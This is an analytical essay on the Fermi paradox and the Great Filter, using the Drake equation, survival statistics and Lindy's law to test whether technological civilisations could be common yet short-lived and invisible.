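# Self-destroying civilisations and the Great Filter: could technological species be common yet invisible at any moment?

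## What is the silence of the sky, and how could short lives explain it?

Astronomers have listened for artificial radio signals for more than sixty years, and they have looked for the waste heat that very large engineering works would give off, but they have not yet confirmed any sign of technology from beyond Earth. Writers on the subject call this absence the Great Silence, or just the silence. A "technological civilisation" is a species, or whatever succeeds it, whose technology could in principle be detected across interstellar distances. Any observable effect of that technology, such as a radio signal or an industrial gas in a planet's air, is a technosignature.

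One possible explanation is that such civilisations arise often but die young, so there are few or none to notice at any given moment. The main alternative, and a simpler one, is that they hardly ever arise.

The silence is puzzling mainly because the Galaxy is old. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2009) writes in *Fermi's Paradox* that settlers or self-copying probes would need between one million and 100 million years to spread through the Galaxy. By comparison, Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the median Earth-like planet is about 6.4 billion years old on the estimate he uses. Civilisations with a head start of nearly two billion years should therefore be common, if planets like ours commonly produce them and if anyone can cross between stars at all.

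### Fermi's question

The puzzle is usually named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950 where everybody was. His companions, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York, understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. Eric Jones's *Where Is Everybody?* (1985) printed letters in which they recalled the conversation more than thirty years later. York, who remembered the most, wrote that Fermi worked through the chances of earthlike planets, of life and of humans, then the likely rise and duration of high technology, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. York also recalled Fermi suggesting that they had not come because interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or because technological civilisation might not last long enough. He told Jones to discount this last part because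 his memory of it was hazy, and Teller doubted that much had come of the conversation. The short-life answer may therefore be as old as the question, but the only evidence for this is York's uncertain memory.

Fermi published nothing on the subject. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, traces the familiar argument to Michael Hart, who wrote in 1975 that extraterrestrials are not here and therefore do not exist. In 1980 Frank Tipler extended it by replacing Hart's colonists with self-reproducing machines, which he thought could explore or colonise the Galaxy in under 300 million years. Senator William Proxmire used the argument in 1981 when he cut off NASA's search for signals. Gray holds that Fermi doubted only interstellar travel. But he quotes York's letter only from the hazy part onwards, and leaves out the sentence in which Fermi concludes that we should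 have had visitors.

Ćirković replied in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016) that the history of a name has no bearing on whether the problem is real. That seems right, but it does not answer Gray's other objection, that Hart's argument requires interstellar travel to be feasible, the Galaxy to fill quickly, Earth to be among the settled worlds, and the settlement to last for many millions of years. Nobody knows that any of this is true. Gray also points out that the lack of signals is a different observation from the lack of visitors, and a weaker one, since searches have covered only a small part of the radio spectrum.

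### The Drake equation

The standard way to estimate how many civilisations there are to hear from is due mainly to the astronomer Frank Drake, who discussed it with colleagues at a conference in November 1961. Carl Sagan (1963), in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, wrote it out with a value for every factor:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

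| Factor | Meaning | Sagan's value |
|---|---|---|
| R | stars that form in the Galaxy per year, averaged over its history | 10 |
| fp | fraction of stars with planets | 1 |
| ne | planets per system with an environment fit for life to begin | 1 |
| fl | fraction of those planets on which life does begin | 1 |
| fi | fraction of inhabited planets on which intelligent life able to manipulate things arises | 0.1 |
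| fc | fraction of those on which an advanced technical civilisation arises | 0.1 |
| L | average lifetime, in years, of a civilisation with the interest and the ability to communicate between stars | 10 million |

N is the number of such civilisations in the Galaxy at one time. The factors before L multiply to give the birth rate, b, which is the number of new civilisations per year. So N = b × L, as long as births and endings roughly balance. In the same way, if ten customers arrive at a shop each hour and each stays half an hour, the shop holds five on average.

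Sagan's birth rate comes to 0.1, or one new civilisation every ten years. Some of the estimates behind it have more support than others. Planets around other stars were still theoretical in 1963; by 2009 Ćirković could count more than 350. But Sagan set fl at 1 partly because he thought life had probably begun at least twice in our Solar System, which nobody has confirmed, and his two values of 0.1 are guesses based on Earth alone.

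L was the hardest factor to estimate, and Sagan said there was not even one known example to go by. He considered two extremes, in which a civilisation either destroys itself within about a hundred years of being able to communicate or learns to live with itself and lasts more than 100 million years. The first would give fewer than ten civilisations in the Galaxy, and the second more than ten million. Sagan thought it reasonable that at least a few per cent survive, which would raise the average L to around ten million years. From this he estimated that there are a million civilisations, the nearest of them several hundred light years away. *Length of time such civilizations release detectable signals into space* (2015) gives Drake's own first figure for L as 10,000 years, which would make N a thousand at Sagan's birth rate. At a colloquium printed in Los Alamos Science (1988), one speaker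 admitted that people usually treat this factor vaguely and move on.

### Hanson's Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, started from expansion instead of signals. Expansion here means lasting spread from star to star, by a species or by its machines. Hanson laid out a path that leads to it, without claiming that his list was complete:

1. the right star system, including organic material
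2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. where we are now
9. a colonisation explosion

Hanson gave humanity's descendants a better than one in a thousand chance of reaching the ninth step, colonising space, within a million years. Life on Earth, including human societies, has kept filling new niches as they opened. Only a few members of a species need to be willing to start, and those who spread come to outnumber those who stay. Once colonies are too far apart for a single disaster to reach them all, expansion should be very hard to stop. Hanson expected it to visibly change whole star systems, for instance by surrounding stars with solar collectors.

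Hanson contrasted this with what he called the one data point, which is that nothing in our past light cone, the set of events whose light is reaching us now, looks like the result of such an explosion. About a billion trillion stars are in view, so something must make it extraordinarily improbable for dead matter to lead to lasting life that spreads through space. Hanson named this the Great Filter. It could act before a species reaches our stage (an early filter), after it (a late filter), or both.

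If the steps behind us were easy, simple arithmetic implies hard ones ahead. Let p be the chance that a given star produces a civilisation at our stage, and q the fraction of those civilisations that go on to expand. With 10²¹ stars, the expected number of expansions is 10²¹ × p × q. We see none, so that number is unlikely to be much above one, and p × q is unlikely to be much above 10⁻²¹. (This treats all stars alike and ignores that we see distant ones as they were long ago; Hanson's appendix handles the delay with an integral over the light cone.) If the first eight steps are fairly easy and one star in a million gets through them, q can be no more than about one in a million billion. If p is instead near 10⁻²¹, q can be close to one and our prospects may be excellent.

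The discoveries people usually hope for, such as radio signals from another civilisation or independently evolved life on Mars, would be bad news for us in Hanson's view, because either would mean that some of the early steps are easy. He guessed that most of the filter lies behind us, in biological steps so unlikely that most planets never complete them. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage escapes nuclear war or ecological collapse. Even that would account for only a factor of a million out of 10²¹, leaving most of the filter to explain.

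The weak point in the argument is the expectation that civilisations will expand. Hanson accepted that if travel between stars is effectively impossible, even for machines, there is much less to explain. The slower the top speed, the smaller the filter.

### Surviving, being detectable and expanding

A late filter does not have to kill anyone, because it could instead keep a civilisation from spreading or being noticed. Discussions of the silence often fail to distinguish these outcomes from extinction.

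A civilisation can go quiet without dying. In *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, the radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner (1973) thought our absorption in science and technology was probably one stage in a long series. Interest would move on, and technology would merely keep things running, so he wrote of the longevity of the "technical state of mind". Sagan's L likewise ends when a civilisation loses interest in communicating, even if its members live on for another billion years. L is safest read as a detectable lifetime, the time during which a civilisation gives off signs that others could notice.

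The reverse can happen too. Tipler's machines would have intelligence comparable to ours and could copy themselves, so they would not need living makers. If the makers died and the machines carried on, a distant astronomer would still see a technological civilisation, and might see it expand.

Our civilisation has not expanded beyond Earth, but its radio and television signals have been leaking into space for decades, and somebody close enough with good enough instruments could detect them. Conversely, a civilisation could expand without being seen only if the systems it settled looked natural. Hanson found this hard to believe, because nearly every colonist everywhere would have to leave the stars looking untouched.

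He also noticed that the Drake equation assumes a civilisation that disappears never comes back. For the earlier steps, the equation uses the chance of reaching the next one, but at our own stage it uses the time until a civilisation disappears. Survivors who rebuilt, or a second intelligent species on the same planet, would add to N.

### The short-life answer

Von Hoerner was the first to work the idea out at length, or at least the first whom Sagan felt he had to answer. *The search for signals from other civilizations* (von Hoerner, 1961) states in its subtitle that the wait for a reply may be longer than the technical state of mind lasts. In 1973 he illustrated this by assuming that the Galaxy has two billion habitable planets, about 15 light years apart, that each goes through one technological period, and that the first such period began five billion years ago. If the period lasts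 100,000 years, which he called a free guess, 40,000 civilisations exist at once, some 500 light years from one another, and a reply takes a thousand years. If it lasts only 1,000 years, his formula gives 400 civilisations about 2,600 light years apart, and a reply would arrive some four thousand years after the civilisation that sent the question had ended.

Sagan replied in 1963 that von Hoerner had been too gloomy about L. He also passed on von Hoerner's hopeful idea that civilisations would tell each other how to avoid self-destruction among the first things they shared, in which case L would grow with N. Three years later Sagan and the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii brought Fermi's question to a wider public in their book *Intelligent Life in the Universe*, though Sagan later could not remember who had told him the story.

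Von Hoerner's account always included dangers other than self-destruction. In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, von Hoerner (1975) also listed overpopulation and, later on, genetic degeneration, and he suspected that civilisations which avoided all of these might do so only by becoming rigid and incurious. He told Gearhart, in *von Hoerner on SETI* (1979), that perhaps civilisations either blow themselves up or stagnate, but he could not see why that should hold "without an exception or two in a billion of cases".

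David Brin's 1983 review of the Great Silence turned the same worry into a general rule, which Ćirković adopts, that we should prefer explanations that rely on few separate causes. Nuclear war can explain the silence only if every civilisation has one, each for its own local reasons. A gamma-ray burst that sterilises a large part of the Galaxy does better because it is a single event. The rule only concerns which explanations to try first, and it would be much weaker if the same physics led every civilisation to the same fatal invention.

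Put as premises, the short-life answer runs as follows.

1. Technological civilisations arise often in the Galaxy, so many came before us.
2. Nearly all of them destroy themselves soon after they become detectable, which keeps b × L so low that our searches would be expected to find nothing.
3. The exceptions are so rare that none has started an expansion we could see.
4. Whatever destroys the makers also stops their machines, or leaves behind machines that neither spread nor do anything visible.
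5. The signals of the dead have already passed Earth, and their ruins are too faint or too short-lived for us to have noticed.

Premises 1 and 2 could explain the absence of signals but not the absence of settlers, because an expansion outlasts the world that began it, and a single one in the past few billion years would be enough to contradict what we see. Premise 2 is also stronger than the silence requires. A Galaxy of civilisations that lose interest in radio after a century and stay at home would look the same from here as one whose civilisations destroy themselves.

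## How many civilisations could have existed if none is visible now?

The short-life answer requires b × L, the birth rate times the detectable lifetime, to be small, but b itself can be large if L is short enough. A Galaxy with no active civilisations today could therefore have had a great many in the past. Calculating how many is simple, but the result depends on a few inputs that nobody has measured.

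The rule N = b × L follows from a short count if every civilisation stays detectable for exactly L years. Those active today must all have started within the last L years, since the earlier ones have finished, and on average b × L of them started in that time. (Light takes time to reach us, so "today" strictly means the moment whose light is arriving now, but with a steady birth rate the average comes out the same.)

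N is only an average. If civilisations arise independently of one another, the number that arise in any fixed period follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none is e^−N, where e is about 2.718.

Assuming that all civilisations last equally long simplifies the sums, but real lifetimes would surely differ, and a few very long ones could dominate the average. *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes*, by the astronomer David Kipping (2021), reaches the same result without that assumption. It gives each civilisation the same risk of collapse every year, so some end almost at once and others far outlast the mean. The total number surviving from all past years is the birth rate divided by the yearly risk. Since the mean lifetime is one over the yearly risk, this is again b × L. Glade, Ballet and Bastien (2011), in *A Stochastic Process Approach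 of the Drake Equation Parameters*, had already derived the Drake equation as a long-run average of random births and deaths. They noted that it could fail if civilisations affect one another. Discovering a long-lived community might change how long the others last, and civilisations would then cluster in time.

The rule also fails for very large values of L, where b × L can exceed the number of stars. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (Kipping and Lewis, 2024) fixes this by allowing births only in empty places. If r is the birth rate per empty place divided by the death rate, the occupied fraction is r / (1 + r), which can never exceed one. Short-lived civilisations would fill so little of the Galaxy that r would be tiny and the fraction practically equal to r, so the simple rule still works for them.

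### Ten million civilisations and an empty sky

If one civilisation arises in the Galaxy every 1,000 years and each stays detectable for 200 years, the average number detectable at any time, N, is 0.2. The chance that no other civilisation is detectable now is then e^−0.2, or about 82%, so even a perfect search would probably find none. Yet at the same rate, ten million civilisations would have arisen over 10 billion years, a round figure for how long the Galaxy has been habitable.

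The result depends strongly on L. In the first three columns below, the birth rate stays at one civilisation per 1,000 years, so ten million arise in every row.

| Detectable lifetime L | N | Chance that no other is active | Most that could have arisen in 10 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 0.2 | 82% | 150 million |
| 1,000 years | 1 | 37% | 30 million |
| 5,000 years | 5 | 0.7% | 6 million |
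| 10,000 years | 10 | 0.005% | 3 million |
| 1 million years | 1,000 | practically zero | 30,000 |

Instead of assuming a fixed birth rate, the last column shows how high b could be before an empty sky became surprising, which here means a chance below 5%. That limits N to about 3, and so b to about 3 / L. These limits assume that we would notice every active civilisation in the Galaxy. We plainly would not, so the true limits are higher.

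For the first row, Kipping would put the chance that we are alone at 90% instead of 82%. The 82% is the chance that the Galaxy has no other civilisation, taking ours as given. Kipping takes as given only that the Galaxy has at least one civilisation, and calculates the chance that it has exactly one. With N this low, we would expect to be alone by either calculation.

In a steady state, the fraction of all civilisations that are alive at any moment is L / T, where L is their average lifetime and T is the length of the habitable era. The astrophysicist Amedeo Balbi and Milan Ćirković give this formula, with T as the age of the Galaxy, in a passage that Centauri Dreams reprints in *Technosignatures and the Age of Civilizations* (2021). For a lifetime of 200 years, the fraction is one in 50 million. Kipping concluded that if T is much longer than the average lifetime, extinct civilisations far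 outnumber living ones, and it may make sense to put more effort into looking for what the extinct ones left behind.

### A ceiling on lifetimes

If we guess the birth rate, the same rule lets us use the silence to limit how long civilisations can last. In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) made the deliberately generous assumption that each of a million Earth-like habitable planets produces one technological civilisation during the 5 billion years in which it can support life. That is one birth every 5,000 years, so N reaches 1 when L is 5,000 years. If technological life is this common and civilisations typically last much longer than 5,000 years, the Galaxy should have others in it now.

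This is an upper bound, and it holds only if the optimistic assumptions are correct. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that they are not predicting how long civilisations last, and that real lifetimes could be far shorter, since humans already have the means to destroy themselves within centuries. Gizmodo's *Astronomers Calculated the Lifespan of Intelligent Civilizations* nevertheless presented 5,000 years as an estimate of how long advanced civilisations survive.

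Of Rahvar and Rouhani's inputs, only the number of planets rests on much observation, and even that is uncertain. *Eta-Earth Revisited II* (Scherf, Lammer and Sproß, 2024) combined star counts, planet surveys and atmospheric models to estimate that 250,000 planets in the Galaxy's disk could keep an atmosphere like Earth's, with a range from about 10,000 to more than seven million. Scherf and his colleagues meant this as a maximum, because they had left out several requirements that nobody can yet quantify. Rahvar and Rouhani started from this estimate, treated anything from 100,000 to ten million as plausible, and settled on a million. Their upper limit on civilisations' lifetimes would be 50,000 years with 100,000 planets and 500 years with ten million.

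Rahvar and Rouhani assume that the chance of a habitable planet ever producing a technological civilisation is 1, because they think evolution tends towards complexity and will reach an industrial species if it has about four billion years. Earth is the only known case, and many biologists would not accept that the outcome was inevitable here. If the chance is instead one in a thousand, the ceiling on how long civilisations last rises to five million years, and the silence gives us almost no reason to suspect that they die young.

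Other researchers' estimates imply birth rates that differ by a factor of about 100,000. AlphaGalileo's *Planets Without Plate Tectonics and too Little Carbon Dioxide* (2025), a conference press release, reports that Scherf and Lammer applied stricter conditions for habitability and found that civilisations would have to last at least 280,000 years for even one other to coexist with ours. By the simple rule, that is roughly one birth every 280,000 years. A calculation in Science News' *Self-destructive civilizations may doom our search for alien intelligence* gives 36 active civilisations if each lasts a century, which implies a birth about every three years. At that rate, N would reach 1 if civilisations lasted just three years. Our radio age has already lasted much longer than that, so either births are rarer or we have missed other civilisations.

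The ceiling is also approximate, because even when N is exactly 1, there is a 37% chance that no other civilisation is active. Under Rahvar and Rouhani's assumptions, that chance falls to 5% only when L reaches about 15,000 years.

They also give a figure of about 100,000 years, which answers a different question. Here they suppose that at least two civilisations do exist at once, and ask how long each must last for one to find the other. A radio signal needs about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy. With two civilisations, they put the typical distance between them at roughly 20,000 light years, which a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would cover in about 200,000 years. Civilisations that last between 5,000 and 100,000 years could therefore overlap and never meet. (Simply overhearing somebody is less demanding, because a signal can arrive after its sender has gone.)

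The 100,000-year figure undermines the 5,000-year one. If a civilisation arises every 5,000 years and each lasts 100,000 years, about twenty exist at any time, and Rahvar and Rouhani consider such lifetimes fully consistent with the silence. By that reasoning, the silence rules out only lifetimes well above 100,000 years, even if every habitable planet produces a civilisation. The 5,000-year limit requires the further assumption that no other civilisation is active now, which no search has established.

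### Simulating the Galaxy

A single birth rate for the whole Galaxy doesn't reflect how much star formation varies by place and time. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) simulated the Galaxy in steps of a million years in *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. In their model, Sun-like stars form at rates that astronomers have reconstructed from the chemistry of existing stars, and the share with Earth-like planets comes from planet surveys. Nearby supernovae sometimes wipe out life on land, which then has to start again.

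These astronomical inputs are based on measurements, but Cai and colleagues had to assume the other three: the rate at which life begins, the time it takes to evolve intelligence, and the chance that intelligent life annihilates itself in each million-year step. They tried several values for each and concluded that the chance of self-annihilation had the largest effect on the number and ages of intelligent species.

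Self-annihilation greatly reduced the peak number of intelligent species. With three billion years for evolution and the faster rate for the origin of life, the peak was about 5.4 million if no species destroyed itself. It dropped to 2,880 when the chance of self-annihilation was 0.5 per step, and to 40 when it was 0.99. Lengthening evolution from one billion years to five had a smaller effect, reducing the peak from 8.7 million to 3.6 million when no species destroyed itself.

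Most of this follows from N = b × L. A species that never destroys itself lasts until its star dies or a supernova destroys it, which may take billions of years. A 0.5 chance of self-destruction per million years shortens the average lifetime more than a thousandfold, to about a million years, and the number of civilisations falls in proportion. The simulation confirms that lifetimes matter a great deal if they vary that much, but it does not show whether they do. Cai and colleagues wrote that they made no attempt to estimate the chance of self-annihilation. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Chilling Alien Theory* nevertheless attributed the silent cosmos to a "high probability" of self-annihilation.

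None of these runs represents a Galaxy in which civilisations typically last a few centuries, because the chance of self-destruction applies to a million years at a time. Even at the highest setting, 0.99, one civilisation in a hundred survives a million years. If the risk is spread evenly over that period, half of all civilisations last longer than about 150,000 years.

The comparison with the origin of life is also odd. Slowing the rate at which life begins by a factor of a million, from 1 to 10⁻⁶ per million years, lowered the peak only from 5.4 million to 4.6 million. But by the formula that Cai and colleagues give, the slower rate would start life on only about one planet in a hundred within ten billion years, so the peak should have fallen at least a hundredfold. They suggest that the large number of planets makes up for the slower rate, but the peak should fall by the same proportion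 however many planets there are. I would therefore not rely on their conclusion that the origin of life hardly matters.

The simulation is more useful as a check on the steady-state assumption. With self-annihilation switched off, the number of intelligent species peaked when the Galaxy was about eight billion years old, then declined until levelling out at around 20 billion years. A constant birth rate is therefore a good assumption for civilisations that last a few thousand years, but a poor one for those that last billions. With short lifetimes, N depends only on recent births, and Kipping reckons that the Galaxy has hardly changed in the last 100 million years. The total number of civilisations that ever arose is harder to estimate because it depends on the birth rate over the Galaxy's whole history.

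### Distance, and civilisations that recover

Even if we knew N, we would not know whether to expect a signal. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, point out that the Galaxy-wide number is probably irrelevant if most civilisations are too far away to detect, and that we have been able to listen for only about 65 years. They calculated the chance that a signal from within a given distance has reached Earth in that time. In their model, each habitable planet moves at random between having no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age", in which its inhabitants can send and receive signals.

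In one example, Spahn and Teufl used Earth's history to set the average length of the first three stages, assumed that 20% of stars have a habitable planet, and guessed that a Space Age lasts 1,000 years. The chance of contact was 23% if signals can be detected from up to 500 light years away, 5.5% for 300 light years and 0.2% for 100. The result depends heavily on the assumed range because the volume of space within range grows with the cube of the distance. They describe their choice of 500 light years as arbitrary but generous.

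They then drew the uncertain values at random 100,000 times. The median chance of contact stayed below 42% even with plenty of habitable planets, and below 6% when they counted only planets that take about as long as Earth to reach a Space Age. These results make the silence look unremarkable, but they had limited the average Space Age to 10,000 years at most, so much of the short-lifetime explanation was already assumed in the inputs.

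A Space Age in this model can also end without the species dying out. In the example, a civilisation that loses its technology has a 90% chance of falling back to the stage of intelligent life, from which it may reach a Space Age again. An intelligent species therefore goes through about five Space Ages on average, typically a million years apart. When Spahn and Teufl cut the risk of extinction at each of those two stages from 10% to 1%, the average rises to about fifty, and their upper estimate of the chance of contact rises from 27% to near certainty.

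N = b × L still works for civilisations that collapse and recover if b counts each civilisation once and L is the sum of all its active periods. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) models those periods for ten imagined futures of our civilisation over the next 1,000 years. In the simulation, technology grows until resources run out or a random disaster strikes. The civilisation then collapses, lies dormant and partially recovers. Depending on the scenario, it is active 38% to 100% of the time.

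Blanco and colleagues suggest that intermittent activity, rather than rarity, may explain the lack of signals, but their numbers give this little support. Being active 38% of the time lowers N by a factor of less than three compared with continuous activity, while estimates of the birth rate differ by factors of many thousands. They also acknowledge that their values for how societies collapse and recover are assumptions chosen to fit each scenario.

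### Has anyone else ever existed?

Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, avoided guessing how long technological species last by asking how many have ever arisen. They called this number A, for archaeology, and wrote it as the number of habitable-zone planets multiplied by the chance that such a planet ever produces a technological species.

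Astronomers have enough data to estimate the number of planets. Frank and Sullivan used a figure of 2 × 10²² stars in the observable universe, nearly all with planets, and an average of 0.2 planets per star in the habitable zone, the range of distances where a planet could have liquid water. That gives 4 × 10²¹ habitable-zone planets, including 60 billion in our Galaxy. They left the chance that any one of these planets produces technology as an unknown, which combines the Drake equation's factors for life, intelligence and technology.

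They could still say how low the chance per planet must be for us to be the only technological species. If it is greater than one in 60 billion, we should expect more than one to have arisen in the Galaxy's history. They set a stricter test for the observable universe, with A at 0.01, meaning that if cosmic history ran a hundred times, we would expect a technological species in only one run. This gives a chance per planet of 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴, which they call the "pessimism line". If A were 1, as in their test for the Galaxy, the figure for the universe would be a hundred times higher.

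The shorter civilisations last, the more easily the Galaxy could have had others and still usually have none. Suppose that 60 billion planets have had 10 billion years to produce technology, and that every civilisation lasts 200 years. If the chance per planet is above one in 60 billion, others have probably existed. If it is below about one in 1,200, the average number active at any moment is less than one. Between these limits, which differ by a factor of 50 million, the Galaxy has probably had other civilisations, perhaps millions of them, but usually has none. If civilisations last ten million years, the limits differ by only a factor of a thousand.

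Frank and Sullivan count 60,000 times as many planets in the Galaxy as Rahvar and Rouhani do because they use a weak requirement, that a planet be in a habitable zone. Fewer suitable planets would move both ends of the range up but leave its width the same, because the width is the habitable era divided by the lifetime.

Nobody knows how hard it is for chemistry to become life, so the real chance could lie on either side of Frank and Sullivan's line. The line's small value, one in 60 billion, is therefore not evidence that others have existed. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, note that some published estimates imply far less than one civilisation in the observable universe, and argue that our own existence counts against such estimates. If the expected number of active civilisations there were below 0.051, there would be less than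 a 5% chance of getting even one. Kipping had argued instead that our existence is no evidence about N, because nobody could observe a Galaxy with no civilisations in it. Even if Baak and Snoek are right, their limit works out at only 8 × 10⁻¹³ active civilisations for our Galaxy, so ours could easily be the only one ever to have arisen here.

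## Could almost every civilisation destroy itself?

If the Galaxy produces one civilisation every 1,000 years and each lasts about 200 years, it will usually be empty. A few long-lived exceptions would change that. Suppose 99% still end after 200 years, but 1% avoid destroying themselves and stay detectable for 100 million years. The mean lifetime rises to about a million years, almost entirely because of the 1%, and N, the average number of civilisations detectable at any moment, rises from 0.2 to about 1,000.

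At this birth rate, 100,000 civilisations have arisen in the last 100 million years, and any long-lived ones would still exist. The expected number of survivors is below one only if fewer than 1 in 100,000 civilisations avoid destroying themselves early. If 3 in 100,000 did, we would expect three survivors, and the chance of there being none would be only 5%.

In general, the fraction of civilisations that escape self-destruction must be smaller than one divided by the number born during a survivor's lifetime. The limit therefore depends on both the birth rate and how long survivors last.

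| One birth every | Most that may escape if survivors last 100 million years | Most that may escape if survivors last a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 330 million |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| 5,000 years | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 280,000 years | 1 in 360 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 10 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

The 5,000-year row uses Rahvar and Rouhani's generous birth rate, and the 280,000-year row uses the rate implied by Scherf and Lammer's stricter conditions for habitability. If civilisations arise only once in ten million years, even a 10% survival rate is compatible with an empty Galaxy. Self-destruction has to be nearly universal only if civilisations are common, as the short-life answer assumes.

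The limits apply only to survivors that stay detectable, not to civilisations that live on quietly. The limit is stricter for survivors that expand. If an expansion never ends and would be visible to us, we would see it today whichever civilisation in the Galaxy's history had started it. At one birth per 1,000 years, fewer than 1 in 10 million civilisations can have started such an expansion.

### Why we would probably find an old one

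In the example with 1% survivors, short-lived civilisations make up 99% of all those that ever arise but only about one in 5,000 of those active at any moment. *Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020) compares this to an old forest, where trees more than a thousand years old might be 1% of all the trees that ever grow but 10% of those standing when someone visits. The paper likewise assumes that the chance of detecting a civilisation is proportional to its lifetime.

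They assumed that every civilisation runs the same risk of ending each year, which would make the civilisations we detect twice as old on average as civilisations in general. The first one we find would probably be older than ours, unless the mean lifetime cannot exceed about 2.7 times our current age. The doubling is small compared with the 1% example, where the average detected civilisation lasts nearly 100 million years, a hundred times the average for all civilisations.

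The assumption of constant risk could be wrong in either direction. A civilisation that has lasted a long time may have learned how to survive, or its growing technology may have given it more ways to destroy itself. Kipping and colleagues chose constant risk because it is the simplest option and roughly matches how long families of organisms last in the fossil record. They acknowledge that the conclusion could reverse if civilisations became much harder to detect as they aged.

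If they are right, an empty sky puts an upper limit on how many civilisations last for millions of years, but we can learn little from it about how the others end.

### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that the longer a technology has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. In *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) applied it to signs of technology that take continuing effort to produce, such as radio transmissions. Long-running transmissions need more energy and upkeep than brief ones, so they should be rarer. But a civilisation that has kept a transmitter running for a thousand years can probably keep it running for a long time to come.

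The probability density of a lifetime L is then proportional to L^−α, so a larger α makes long lifetimes rarer. If the expected remaining lifetime is always a times the current age, α equals 2 + 1/a. For example, α is 3 if something can always expect to last as long again as it already has. The law can also refer to the median remaining lifetime instead of the mean, and α then only has to exceed 1.

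The exponent α determines how long the first emission we detect is likely to last. Balbi and Grimaldi found that with α between 1 and 2, the first detection could easily be of something that lasts hundreds of millions of years. The advantage of long-lived emissions fades above 2 and essentially disappears above 3. At exactly 3, there is a 95% chance that the first emission we detect lasts less than 20 years in total. The 20-year figure assumes a minimum lifetime of one year. With a minimum of 100 years, it would be about 2,000 years.

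By the same mathematics, long-lived civilisations could be very rare even without any special cause of death. Suppose that civilisations follow Lindy's law, with lifetimes from 100 years to a billion years, and that one arises every 1,000 years. If α is 3, the mean lifetime is 200 years, N is 0.2, and only one civilisation in a trillion lasts more than 100 million years. If α is 2, N is about 1.6. If α is 1.5, N is about 300, and the silence becomes very hard to explain.

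So a steep enough Lindy's law would easily satisfy the 1 in 100,000 limit, even though each civilisation becomes safer as it ages. But nobody has measured α for civilisations, and the argument about energy use concerns transmitters. If its owners switch a transmitter off to save power, it counts as short-lived in this model, even if they survive for millions of years.

Balbi and Grimaldi also calculated how many emissions the Galaxy must have produced for one to be detectable from Earth now. If α is above about 2 and the birth rate is steady, the Galaxy must have produced around ten billion, or one a year for its whole history. They point out that this is no higher than the Galaxy's star formation rate. It is still a high rate for technological emissions, although one civilisation could produce many of them.

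### Must one cause catch every species?

Species on other worlds would presumably differ from us, and from one another, in their biology, politics and attitudes to risk. Some might have nothing like states or wars. Some species would escape any cause of death that depends on such details, and the short-life answer works only if very few escape.

*Fermi and Lotka* (2018) objects that we know of no single lethal effect that could work with nearly 100% efficiency, at the same stage of development, on virtually every habitable planet. *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* considers the possibility that fewer than one civilisation in a billion ever becomes large. Nuclear war, natural disasters, technological accidents and a decision not to grow could each hold some civilisations back, but according to the paper, it is hard to imagine that they stop all but so few. Ćirković notes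 that the list of technologies a species might use to destroy itself has grown since the Cold War, but he has the same objection to all of them as to nuclear war.

One reply is that a modest risk is enough if it never goes away. If every civilisation faced a constant 0.1% chance of destruction per year, about 37% would survive the first 1,000 years, but only 1 in 22,000 would survive 10,000 years. About 1 in 100,000 would survive 11,500 years, and fewer than one in 10⁴³ would survive 100,000 years. Civilisations can die in different ways and at different times, as long as their yearly risks are similar.

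The difficulty with the compounding argument is that the risk has to stay constant. If it fell to zero after 5,000 years, about 1 in 150 civilisations would survive. If one civilisation were born every 1,000 years and the survivors lasted 100 million years, the Galaxy would now have about 670 of them. Settling a second planet would also reduce the risk. If two planets each had an independent 0.1% risk per year, and either could resettle the other within a century of a disaster, the risk of losing both would be only about 0.02% per year, a fifth of the risk for one planet. Further settlements would reduce it again. The argument therefore works best for dangers that arrive before a civilisation can spread, or that can follow it when it does.

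Several hazards together could also destroy almost every civilisation, even if none could alone. *Avoiding the "Great Filter"* (Jiang, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) lists nuclear war, pathogens, artificial intelligence, asteroid and comet impacts, and climate change. It doesn't estimate how many civilisations each would destroy, but if each destroyed 90% of those that reached it, and the hazards were independent, 1 in 100,000 would survive all five. The hazards may not be independent, though, because a species cautious enough to avoid nuclear war might also be careful with pathogens and its climate. If even one species in a thousand were cautious enough to avoid all the self-inflicted dangers, too many would survive.

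A more direct reply is that the same technology could destroy them all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives two conditions for this kind of filter: virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations must discover the technology, and the discovery must almost always lead to disaster. Advanced AI and biotechnology are both candidates.

### Lethal biotechnology in many hands

The physician John Sotos argues in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018) that any intelligent species produced by evolution must have a system of heredity. No such system copies perfectly, so the species will have genetic diseases and a strong motive to learn to cure them. The knowledge needed to cure a genetic disease can also be used to cause one. Because interstellar travel is much harder than biotechnology, a civilisation would normally face this danger while its whole population still lives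 on one planet.

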